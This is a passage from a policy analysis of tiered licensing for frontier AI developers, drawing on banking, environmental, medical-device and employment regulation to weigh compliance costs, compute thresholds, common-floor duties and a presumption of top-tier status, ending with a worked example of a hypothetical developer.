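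The hardest lesson to write into law concerns how supervisors respond to lighter rules. When Congress loosened the rules for a class of banks, examiners took this as a sign that they should also scrutinise those banks less. An AI agency might likewise send its least experienced staff to a light tier, although models wrongly classified as low-risk would be there. A statute could state that a lighter tier reduces a licensee's duties but not the regulator's power to inspect, and could set a minimum number of inspections. It could also require a fresh assessment whenever a developer moves up a tier, so that the regulator doesn't start from the earlier rating. None of this would help if the regulator found problems and let them stand, as happened with the liquidity breach, even though Silicon Valley Bank was licensed and its supervisors had strong powers over it.

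Other parts of the case don't apply to AI. Bank rules rely on capital buffers, and a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss from any source. AI developers have nothing comparable, since no reserve can make up for stolen weights. The government can also close a failed bank overnight, protect its depositors and sell what is left, but it can't recall a model that thieves have copied.

Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential partly because bad news can itself start a run. An AI regulator would have a different reason for secrecy. Publishing a developer's security weaknesses could help attackers until the developer fixes them, but it wouldn't make the models more dangerous. The regulator could therefore publish many of its findings after a short delay, which would make it harder for them to accumulate unnoticed, as 31 did at Silicon Valley Bank.

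## What uniform rules cost weaker models and smaller developers

People who want lighter duties for some developers often treat small companies and weak models as one group. When Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted Anthropic's letter in its analysis of the bill, along with a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. These three groups wanted the law to "focus on model risk, not developer size", because small companies can build dangerous models too. They also represent large companies, whose smaller competitors the bill would exempt.

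A uniform rule can be too heavy for a small company because the company has little money, or for a weak model because there is little harm to prevent. A revenue threshold helps with only the first problem. Large companies release weak models as well as strong ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and a small company can build a dangerous model, like Heron in the earlier example.

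### Fixed costs and company size

The standard economic case for tiers comes from *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985). In its model, a regulator taxes firms for the harm they do to others, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. If large firms can comply more cheaply relative to their size, a tiered rule can sometimes be Pareto-superior to a uniform one, making someone better off and nobody worse off. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* adds that the benefits of a rule generally grow in proportion to a firm's size, while part of the cost is fixed.

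Suppose a rule costs each company a fixed $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, and 0.1% for one with $5 billion. If the companies run factories and the rule prevents 2 cents of pollution damage per dollar of revenue, it prevents $1 million of damage at the small company and $100 million at the large one. In general, if the fixed cost is F and the rule prevents h dollars of harm per dollar of revenue, the rule is worth applying only to companies with revenue above F/h, in this case $250 million, because at smaller companies it costs more than the harm it prevents.

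The harm an AI developer might cause depends much more on its model than on its revenue. Suppose complying with the same duties costs $5 million per model, and this prevents $1 million of expected harm from a weak model and $100 million from a strong one.

| Developer | Cost as a share of revenue | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, weak model | 10% | $1 million | −$4 million |
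| Small company, strong model | 10% | $100 million | $95 million |
| Large company, weak model | 0.1% | $1 million | −$4 million |
| Large company, strong model | 0.1% | $100 million | $95 million |

A revenue threshold that exempts both small companies saves $4 million on the weak model but loses $95 million on the strong one. It also still makes the large company spend $5 million on a weak model for little benefit. Brock and Evans's argument therefore supports lighter duties for small AI developers only if their models are mostly weak.

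A company's size still affects whether it can survive. If the small company's profit is $4 million a year, the duties turn it into a loss, and the company may close or drop the model, leaving customers without the product. When the model is strong, the government could avoid this by paying for some of the testing instead of waiving the duties.

Research on US companies in general shows that mid-sized firms, not the smallest, spend the largest share of their labour costs on regulatory tasks. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites Trebbi and Zhang's estimate that an average firm spends 1.34%. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, the share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, when it is 40% to 50% higher than at the smallest firms, and then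 falls. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers attribute this pattern to fixed costs and to tiering. Exemptions shield small firms, and large firms save money by hiring specialists, while mid-sized firms have outgrown the exemptions but are too small to spread the fixed costs well.

### How firms behave near a threshold

Companies show how much a rule costs them by what they give up to avoid it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests, a new consumer regulator and a cap on debit card fees. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang, 2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared bank sizes over roughly five years before and after the law. Among banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, counted once per quarter, 48% of observations were below $10 billion before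 the law and 77% were afterwards. The share of banks just below the threshold that went on to cross it for a full year fell from about 15% to 7%. Morgan and Yang found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, which suggests that the threshold caused the change.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses this bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. It assumes that bank sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve, and calculates how large a tax on profits would produce the same bunching below the threshold. The estimated cost is 0.41% of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold, plus 0.11% at a second threshold of $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. In surveys, banks had put the cost at 1.8% to 9.9% of profits. This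 gap is a reason for caution about companies' own estimates of what AI rules would cost them.

The rules still changed how banks grew. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly. The effect on the wider economy seems to have been small. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the law reduced the output of firms that depend on bank loans by about 0.02%, although they leave out nonbank lenders.

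French employment law had a much larger effect. A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. From that gap and the shortage of larger firms, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Firms that would have been slightly above the threshold stayed at 49, while more productive firms crossed it but hired fewer people than they would have without the rules. They estimated a loss of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained because they could hire more cheaply without taking on the extra duties.

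These percentages don't carry over to AI, because AI has few frontier developers and its market for computing has no equivalent of the French minimum wage. But AI developers would have a similar reason to stay just below a compute threshold. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to just under 10^26 to avoid licensing. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, better training methods would make up for the lost compute in about 20 days. Making up for a cut from 3 × 10^26 to the same level would take about seven and a half months, so a developer planning a run of that size would probably exceed the threshold and accept licensing. The scale is uncertain, but it suggests that developers close to the threshold would lose little by bunching below it.

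For business regulation in general, the Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* finds that tiers can raise the net benefit of a rule but discourage small firms from growing past the threshold. A uniform regime has this problem only at the point where its requirements begin to apply, while a tiered one has it at every threshold.

### What frontier AI rules would cost

Most published cost estimates cover reporting, testing and documentation. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this is 333 hours per company if all 15 have to report. Three business groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency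 payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

The most detailed estimate for Europe comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules and was trying to show that they were affordable. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation, and assumed that five extra staff would work on each model for at least three months.

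| Cost per model | Model of 10^24 operations | Model of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Of these estimates, the one for external evaluations is closest to an audit price. It is a guess at what a mature market would charge, because academics and nonprofits did most such work at the time, at costs that did not reflect market prices.

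The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society assumed that a developer would buy its chips, which brought the cost of a 10^26 model to about €2 billion and made the compliance cost of about €1.4 million equal to 0.07% of it. The usual estimate of the computing cost alone is about $100 million, which raises the compliance share to roughly 1.6%. Either share is small for a frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

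Higher cost estimates usually concern AI systems other than frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, many of which cost far less to build than a frontier model, so a fixed compliance cost is a larger share of their total cost.

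The EU code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply, gives no cost figure. It says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, reviewed the second draft and thought big companies would have little trouble complying with its duties for such models, with one exception (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

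#### Who already does the work

Cost estimates also depend on what developers would have done without the law. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher figure for the AI Act than the European Commission had, partly because it included the cost of setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. The Commission's assumption fits established companies, but a new company may have to build the system from scratch, for around €330,000.

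SB 53 also costs newcomers more than established developers. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Complying would therefore add little to Anthropic's costs, while a newcomer that grew past the $500 million revenue threshold without a safety framework would have to write one and build the procedures to implement it. Because an established developer can support a strict uniform rule at little cost to itself, its support is weak evidence that the rule would be cheap for others.

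#### Safeguards and delay

O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing a product to meet a standard. Substantive costs can be much larger. In nuclear power, quality requirements add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to that of steel. OpenAI's new monitoring has a 20% overhead, which would add $20 million to a $100 million computing bill. That is more than ten times The Future Society's total estimate for a model of 10^26 operations.

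Delay can cost about as much. A 60-day wait for a permit would cost Heron's developer $14.4 million in idle chips. If Heron were harmless, the wait would add almost no safety. The evidence therefore gives little support to complaints about paperwork and more to complaints about uniform safeguards and waiting times, which affect weak models at companies of every size.

AI may reduce some of these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, expect models to run many of the required tests, write reports and deal with regulators. This would help small companies most, because they have fewer specialists. They suggest that lawmakers could delay a law's start until AI can do most of the compliance work below a set cost. But a dangerous model might arrive before cheap compliance tools do, and software can't guard a data centre or speed up a government review.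 Automation may therefore make uniform reporting duties affordable, but it is a weaker reason to delay security duties.

### Who a 10^26 line covers

#### Open-weight developers

A compute threshold covers developers only if their training runs are large enough, whether or not they release open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that the trade groups named as a small developer of powerful models, trained its V3 model with 37 billion active weights on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the US threshold. The trade groups said SB 53 missed models like DeepSeek's because it focused on developer size, but the compute threshold would have excluded V3 regardless of DeepSeek's revenue.

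Above the licensing threshold, an open-weight developer could not meet some uniform duties, however much it spent. It can't keep published weights secret, monitor people who run the model on their own computers, or withdraw the copies. A licence that required all three would in effect ban open release. Such a ban may be right for a model that can help build a weapon, but for a harmless model it would destroy most of the value to outside researchers and small companies. To allow open release, a law has to end those duties at publication and require a decision beforehand on whether the model is safe to publish.

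#### Academic researchers

Universities are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A university with 100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 79 years to complete a run of that size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers, and SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster to help them.

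A uniform regime could still affect academics indirectly. Many rely on open-weight models because they can inspect and change them. If licensing discouraged companies from publishing weights, academics would have fewer models to study.

#### Companies that fine-tune

Of the three groups, companies that fine-tune someone else's model are the most likely to be covered by a carelessly drafted law. The July FRONTIER Act could cover them because its compute count may include the original developer's training run.

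*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, fine-tuning above that threshold would cost over $15 million, which probably only a large organisation could afford. A company that fine-tuned for a few hours would have no new duties. A small amount of fine-tuning can still remove a model's safeguards, but the original developer is better placed to test for that before publishing the weights.

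The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act counted some distilled models as frontier models, but a developer counted as large only if it had also spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A small company that distilled one model for $6 million would therefore have been exempt from the duties on large developers.

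### Whether a high scope line is enough

A legislature may not need tiers to protect universities, most startups and many open-weight developers if a 10^26 compute threshold already exempts them. O'Keefe and Frazier call compute a reasonable proxy for a developer's ability to pay, because any company that can afford that much must have plenty of capital. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier version of the bill, put the cost of a training run of that size in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than early-stage startups can afford.

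Most startups would be outside the FRONTIER Act even if it had no tiers, because they have never trained a model with 10^26 operations. The bill's sponsors credit the tiers with some of this effect of the compute threshold. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Franklin says the bill concentrates on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not on startups.

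This is a good reply for now to the claim that uniform rules crush small companies, but it gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 30% a year. In four years the same run will cost about $35 million, and a fixed compliance cost of $5 million will rise from 5% of the training cost to 14%. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten, warn that an outdated threshold would cover many more companies and draw regulators' attention away from the greatest risks.

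A fixed threshold can cover more institutions over time, as has happened in banking. The International Center for Law & Economics' *TLDR Financial Threshholds* (2026), which is critical of such rules, notes that Congress did not index the $10 billion threshold for debit card fees. That threshold now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80. A legislature can prevent this in AI licensing by regularly raising the compute threshold, but that would exempt more small, dangerous models.

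A high threshold also gives no relief for weak models made by companies above it. If a licence covers everything a developer releases, a cheap model may have to wait for the same review as the flagship, as Terra and Luna did during OpenAI's 13-day preview. The company can withstand the delay, but customers have to wait for a product that poses little risk.

Developers below the threshold save money because they have no duties, so Heron's developer wouldn't have to protect the model's weights or report their theft.

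## Combining a common floor with tiers

A common floor is the set of duties that every licensee owes, whatever its tier. Reporting stolen weights would cost Heron's developer almost nothing unless someone stole them, but defending the weights against a foreign intelligence service would be expensive from the first day. A law can therefore require every licensee to report theft and only some to maintain that level of defense. According to Rep. Trahan's office, each tier of the July FRONTIER Act carries the duties of the tiers below it, so the lowest tier's duties form a common floor.

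A common floor that is inexpensive to meet also makes a lower threshold for coverage easier to justify. If most covered developers only had to name a responsible officer, secure their weights against ordinary theft and report incidents, a legislature could include models like Heron without much harm to their developers.

### Sorting the duties

To decide whether a duty belongs in the common floor or in a tier, a legislature can ask whether the duty must apply before anyone knows what the model can do. If so, a test result would come too late to trigger it. The legislature can also ask whether the cost of compliance rises with the model's risk. If it does, a licensee with a harmless model pays little even when the duty applies to everyone. Otherwise, the duty belongs in the floor only if compliance is cheap.

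| Family | Duty | Needed before testing? | Does its cost rise with risk? | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Limit and log access to weights | Yes | No, but it is cheap | Floor |
| Security | Isolate models during hacking tests | Yes | Yes, since weak models need few such tests | Floor |
| Security | Defend weights against state-backed thieves | Yes | No, and it is expensive | Upper tier |
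| Governance | Name a responsible senior officer | Yes | No, but it is cheap | Floor |
| Governance | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down | Yes | Partly, since a weak model needs a simpler plan | Floor |
| Governance | Set up an independent board committee | No | No, it depends more on company size | Upper tier |
| Assurance | Report safety incidents | Yes | Yes, since harmless models cause few | Floor |
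| Assurance | Undergo continuous outside assessment | Partly | No, and it is expensive | Upper tier |
| Assurance | Get approval before release | No | Partly, since a weak model may still wait in the queue | Upper tier |

The June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 came close to this arrangement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) groups the bill's duties by when they applied. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against unauthorised access, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and name senior staff responsible for compliance. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and add reasonable safeguards. The bill applied both sets of duties to every covered developer, but a licensing law could use the pre-training duties as its floor and vary the pre-release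 duties by tier.

Outside audits can have a floor too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier AI (defined as systems no more than a year behind the most advanced). The next level is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a law requiring them today would in practice be a ban.

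The hardest duty to assign to either the floor or a tier is defending model weights against state-backed thieves, because a developer needs the defences early but not every developer can afford them. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggests that if forecasts show a model might reach the highest risk level before its next evaluation, the developer should have to apply that level's safeguards in advance or stop developing the model. This would cover the period between evaluations, but only if developers forecast honestly and accurately.

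### Starting in the top tier

Another solution is to treat every licensee as top-tier until it supplies evidence that a lighter tier is enough. The expensive security is then in place from the start of training, and evaluations can only remove duties.

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, calls this kind of rule a regulatory penalty default. The regulator sets a harsh default and lets a company escape it by offering an acceptable alternative. To do so, the company has to disclose information it already has or gather more. The idea comes from contract law, where a harsh default can push the better-informed party to reveal a risk it would otherwise keep quiet about.

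An AI developer in a tier that starts light would have little to gain from a better test. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that environmental law similarly encourages companies to stay silent about possible harm, because it doesn't make them assess the harm and subjects them to more regulation if they do.

Suppose a test costs $3 million and has a 70% chance of clearing a harmless model, which would save its developer $20 million in top-tier duties. If the model starts in the top tier, the test saves the developer $14 million on average, so the developer will pay for it. If the model starts in the light tier, the same $3 million test can only leave it there or move it to a higher tier.

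The presumption also changes who pays when an evaluation is inconclusive.

| Result of the evaluation | Tiers that start light | Presumption of the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive, and the model is dangerous | The public bears the risk | The developer pays for protection the public needs |
| Inconclusive, and the model is harmless | Nobody loses | The developer pays for protection nobody needs |
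| Wrongly clears a dangerous model | The public bears the risk | The public bears the risk |
| Wrongly flags a harmless model | The developer pays | The developer pays |

The two designs differ only when the evaluation is inconclusive. An evaluation that confidently but wrongly clears a model does as much harm under the presumption as without it. Developers have a reason to produce such a result, since a test that fails to bring out a model's abilities looks like evidence of safety. The regulator should therefore ask for proof that the test works. A developer could run it on another model known to have the dangerous capability. If the test clears that model too, the regulator should disregard the first result.

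#### Medical devices

The Class III default for new types of medical device is a presumption of this kind. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021), Congress created a process for moving such devices to a lower class in 1997 to spare the agency and manufacturers unnecessary expense. The manufacturer must explain the device's probable risks and show that lighter controls can deal with them. The FDA must decide within 120 days, and if it declines the request, the device stays in Class III.

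A successful request also helps competitors, because they can compare later devices with the one the agency has reclassified. For example, the FDA moved a resorbable shoulder spacer to Class II and expected this to improve patients' access to such products. An AI regulator could publish its decisions in the same way, so that other developers don't have to prove the same point again.

#### SB 1047's exemption

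The closest AI precedent is an early version of SB 1047, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer had the full set of duties unless it could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that couldn't certify this before training could train under full safeguards and test the model afterwards.

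Under the bill, a developer that wrongly certified a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This encouraged developers to admit errors, but it couldn't undo a theft that had already happened.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a developer could also qualify before training by arguing that its model would be strictly weaker than one already exempt. Each model in a chain of such comparisons has to be weaker than the one before, so the chain can't drift towards more dangerous models the way the FDA's chains of similar devices can. But the developer is still predicting what an untrained model will be able to do, so the regulator should require a test once training ends.

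In June 2024 an Assembly committee removed the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had called it a "perpetual catch-22", because developers had to judge a model before they were allowed to train it. The Chamber's criticism overstates the problem, at least for the earlier version, which let developers train under the full duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a stronger objection, that exempting some models completely made little sense when the bill treated all models above its compute threshold as inherently risky. A common floor would answer this objection, because a developer that proved its case for an exemption would still have some duties.

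### When nobody can show that a model is safe

The presumption's main weakness is that a developer may be unable to produce the evidence even if its model is harmless. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, has this problem. It requires a business to warn people it exposes to listed chemicals, unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Karkkainen points out that many polluters can't do the necessary risk assessment, and that opponents can challenge an assessment in court.

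Under the law, a state agency can set an exposure level that counts as safe, and a business that stays below it needs no assessment of its own. This gave companies a reason to help the agency set these levels, and California has established nearly 300. An AI regulator could similarly publish a list of cheap tests and the scores below which a model may move to a lower tier. That would help developers of weak models, including small companies that can't afford a full evaluation.

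A route to a lower tier wouldn't help developers at the frontier, where evaluators may be unable to clear any model for it, so the law shouldn't promise them one.

The standard of proof also matters. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research paper, analyses the trade-off between deterring harmful acts and discouraging useful ones that authorities might punish by mistake. In licensing, a very high standard keeps more of the dangerous models in the top tier, but it also discourages developers from building harmless ones.

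A regulator can limit this drawback by applying the presumption only to severe dangers. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) assigns a device to Class III when there is too little information to support a lower class and the device is life-supporting, especially important to health, or potentially an unreasonable risk. An AI law could likewise presume that a model might help build a weapon, but not that it might give poor tax advice. It could also lift duties one at a time, so that a developer that has ruled out the model helping with pathogens can drop the related safeguards while continuing to test it for hacking.

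A licensing agency must not profit from refusing to move a developer to a lower tier. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, found that agencies have an incentive to keep companies in a higher risk category when those companies pay higher fees. A licensing agency that depended on top-tier fees would have the same incentive to reject good evidence for moving a developer down.

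### Oversight of the lightest tier

Black and Baldwin worked with four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland on how to handle sites the agencies considered low-risk. They point out that in practice "low risk" means low priority, and that these sites can still cause harm. A site may change its processes, its managers may become careless, or many small discharges may together pollute a river.

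They separate activities that couldn't do serious harm from those that could but have good controls. They also separate stable risks from those that may change or accumulate before the regulator's next review. Both distinctions are useful for AI.

| Why the risk is low | Example in AI | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Little potential for harm, stable | An old, weak model that its developer no longer updates | Register it and test it occasionally |
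| Little potential for harm, but may change or accumulate | A weak model in further training, or one that runs as thousands of agents | Test it after major changes and monitor how widely it is used |
| Good controls, stable | A capable model on a well-protected server | Audit the controls |
| Good controls, but may change | A capable model whose safeguards change every month | Keep it in a heavier tier |

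If a law sets tiers by what a model can do without safeguards, both capable models would be in a heavier tier anyway. The lightest tier should then contain only weak models and any dangerous ones that the tests missed.

The regulator can identify licensees that need closer inspection without visiting every one. Black and Baldwin describe a workshop on septic tanks, of which there are hundreds of thousands in England, Wales and Ireland. Inspecting each one regularly was not feasible, so the participants suggested sampling nearby water and using the results to decide where to look more closely. For AI models, the regulator could run a short set of tests through the same online access that customers use, and follow up on surprising scores.

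An AI regulator could also rely on inspections that already take place. In England and Wales, the Environment Agency used assurance companies that were already checking pig and poultry farms for supermarkets. The companies inspected each farm every year and sent the agency the results, and the agency cut its own visits from twice a year to once every three years. An AI regulator could similarly use reports from insurers or large customers, but it would still need to check the inspectors' work.

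Even a few random inspections are useful. Suppose 60 licensees are in the lightest tier and the regulator thoroughly tests 12 a year, chosen at random. If one of them has a dangerous model, the regulator has only a 20% chance of testing it in a given year. If a faulty screening test has misplaced six licensees, the chance of testing at least one of those six is about 75%. Spot checks are therefore better at exposing a bad screening method than at finding a single dangerous model. Once inspectors find one error, they can recheck every model that passed the same screen.

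Inspections that focus on one theme, such as protection against insider theft, save time but can be too narrow. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive moved to themed inspections, some inspectors were unsure what to do about hazards that weren't on their list. An inspector who visits an AI developer to check access logs should also have the power to act on a poorly isolated test of a model's hacking ability.

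Black and Baldwin suggest that oversight should also depend on a company's willingness and ability to comply, with the lightest oversight for companies that have both. For example, a small laboratory that wants to comply but has no security specialist may need advice more than a fine.

Placement in a light tier should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A decision to move a model to a lighter tier could lapse in the same way when the developer trains the model further or gives it powerful new tools.

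### One licensee under three regimes

Suppose a developer, Rowan, trains a model called Kestrel with 2 × 10^26 operations from 1 January to 30 April. Evaluators spend May and June testing whether Kestrel can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and report on 30 June that they can't tell. On 1 December, a better test shows whether it can.

Floor duties cost Rowan $0.5 million a month. The full set, which adds strong security and continuous outside assessment, costs $4 million a month. The uniform regime requires the full set from everyone. The evaluation-tiered regime requires it only after a test finds a dangerous capability, and then allows four months to install the security. The third regime has a floor and places Rowan in the top tier by default.

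| | Uniform | Evaluation-tiered | Floor with presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 January | Full duties | Floor duties | Full duties |
| After the unclear result of 30 June | Full duties; release needs approval | Floor duties; Rowan may release Kestrel | Full duties; release needs approval |
| If Kestrel proves harmless on 1 December | Full duties continue | Floor duties continue | Floor duties from 1 February, after a two-month review |
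| If Kestrel proves dangerous on 1 December | Full duties continue | Full duties by 1 April | Full duties continue |
| Cost of these duties over two years if Kestrel is harmless | $96 million | $12 million | $57.5 million |

If Kestrel is harmless, the presumption saves Rowan $38.5 million compared with uniform rules, but costs it $45.5 million more than evaluation tiers would. An earlier conclusive test would reduce the extra cost.

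If Kestrel is dangerous, evaluation tiers leave its finished weights under basic security for 11 months, from the end of April to the following 1 April. Rowan can also sell access without weapons safeguards for five months before the better test. The other two regimes require strong security throughout, and they let the regulator make safeguards a condition of release while the result is unclear.

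Suppose the June evaluation had wrongly cleared Kestrel. All three regimes would probably have let Rowan release it without weapons safeguards, because release approval also depends on the evaluation under the uniform regime and the presumption. Uniform rules would still have protected the weights. Under the presumption, the strong security would have ended on 1 September, after a two-month review, and the weights would have been as exposed as under evaluation tiers until a spot check or an incident revealed the mistake.

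The regulator could reduce this danger by lifting the duties in stages. Continuous assessment could end first, because an assessor can return within weeks if new evidence appears. Strong security for the weights should end last, after a second, independent test, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.
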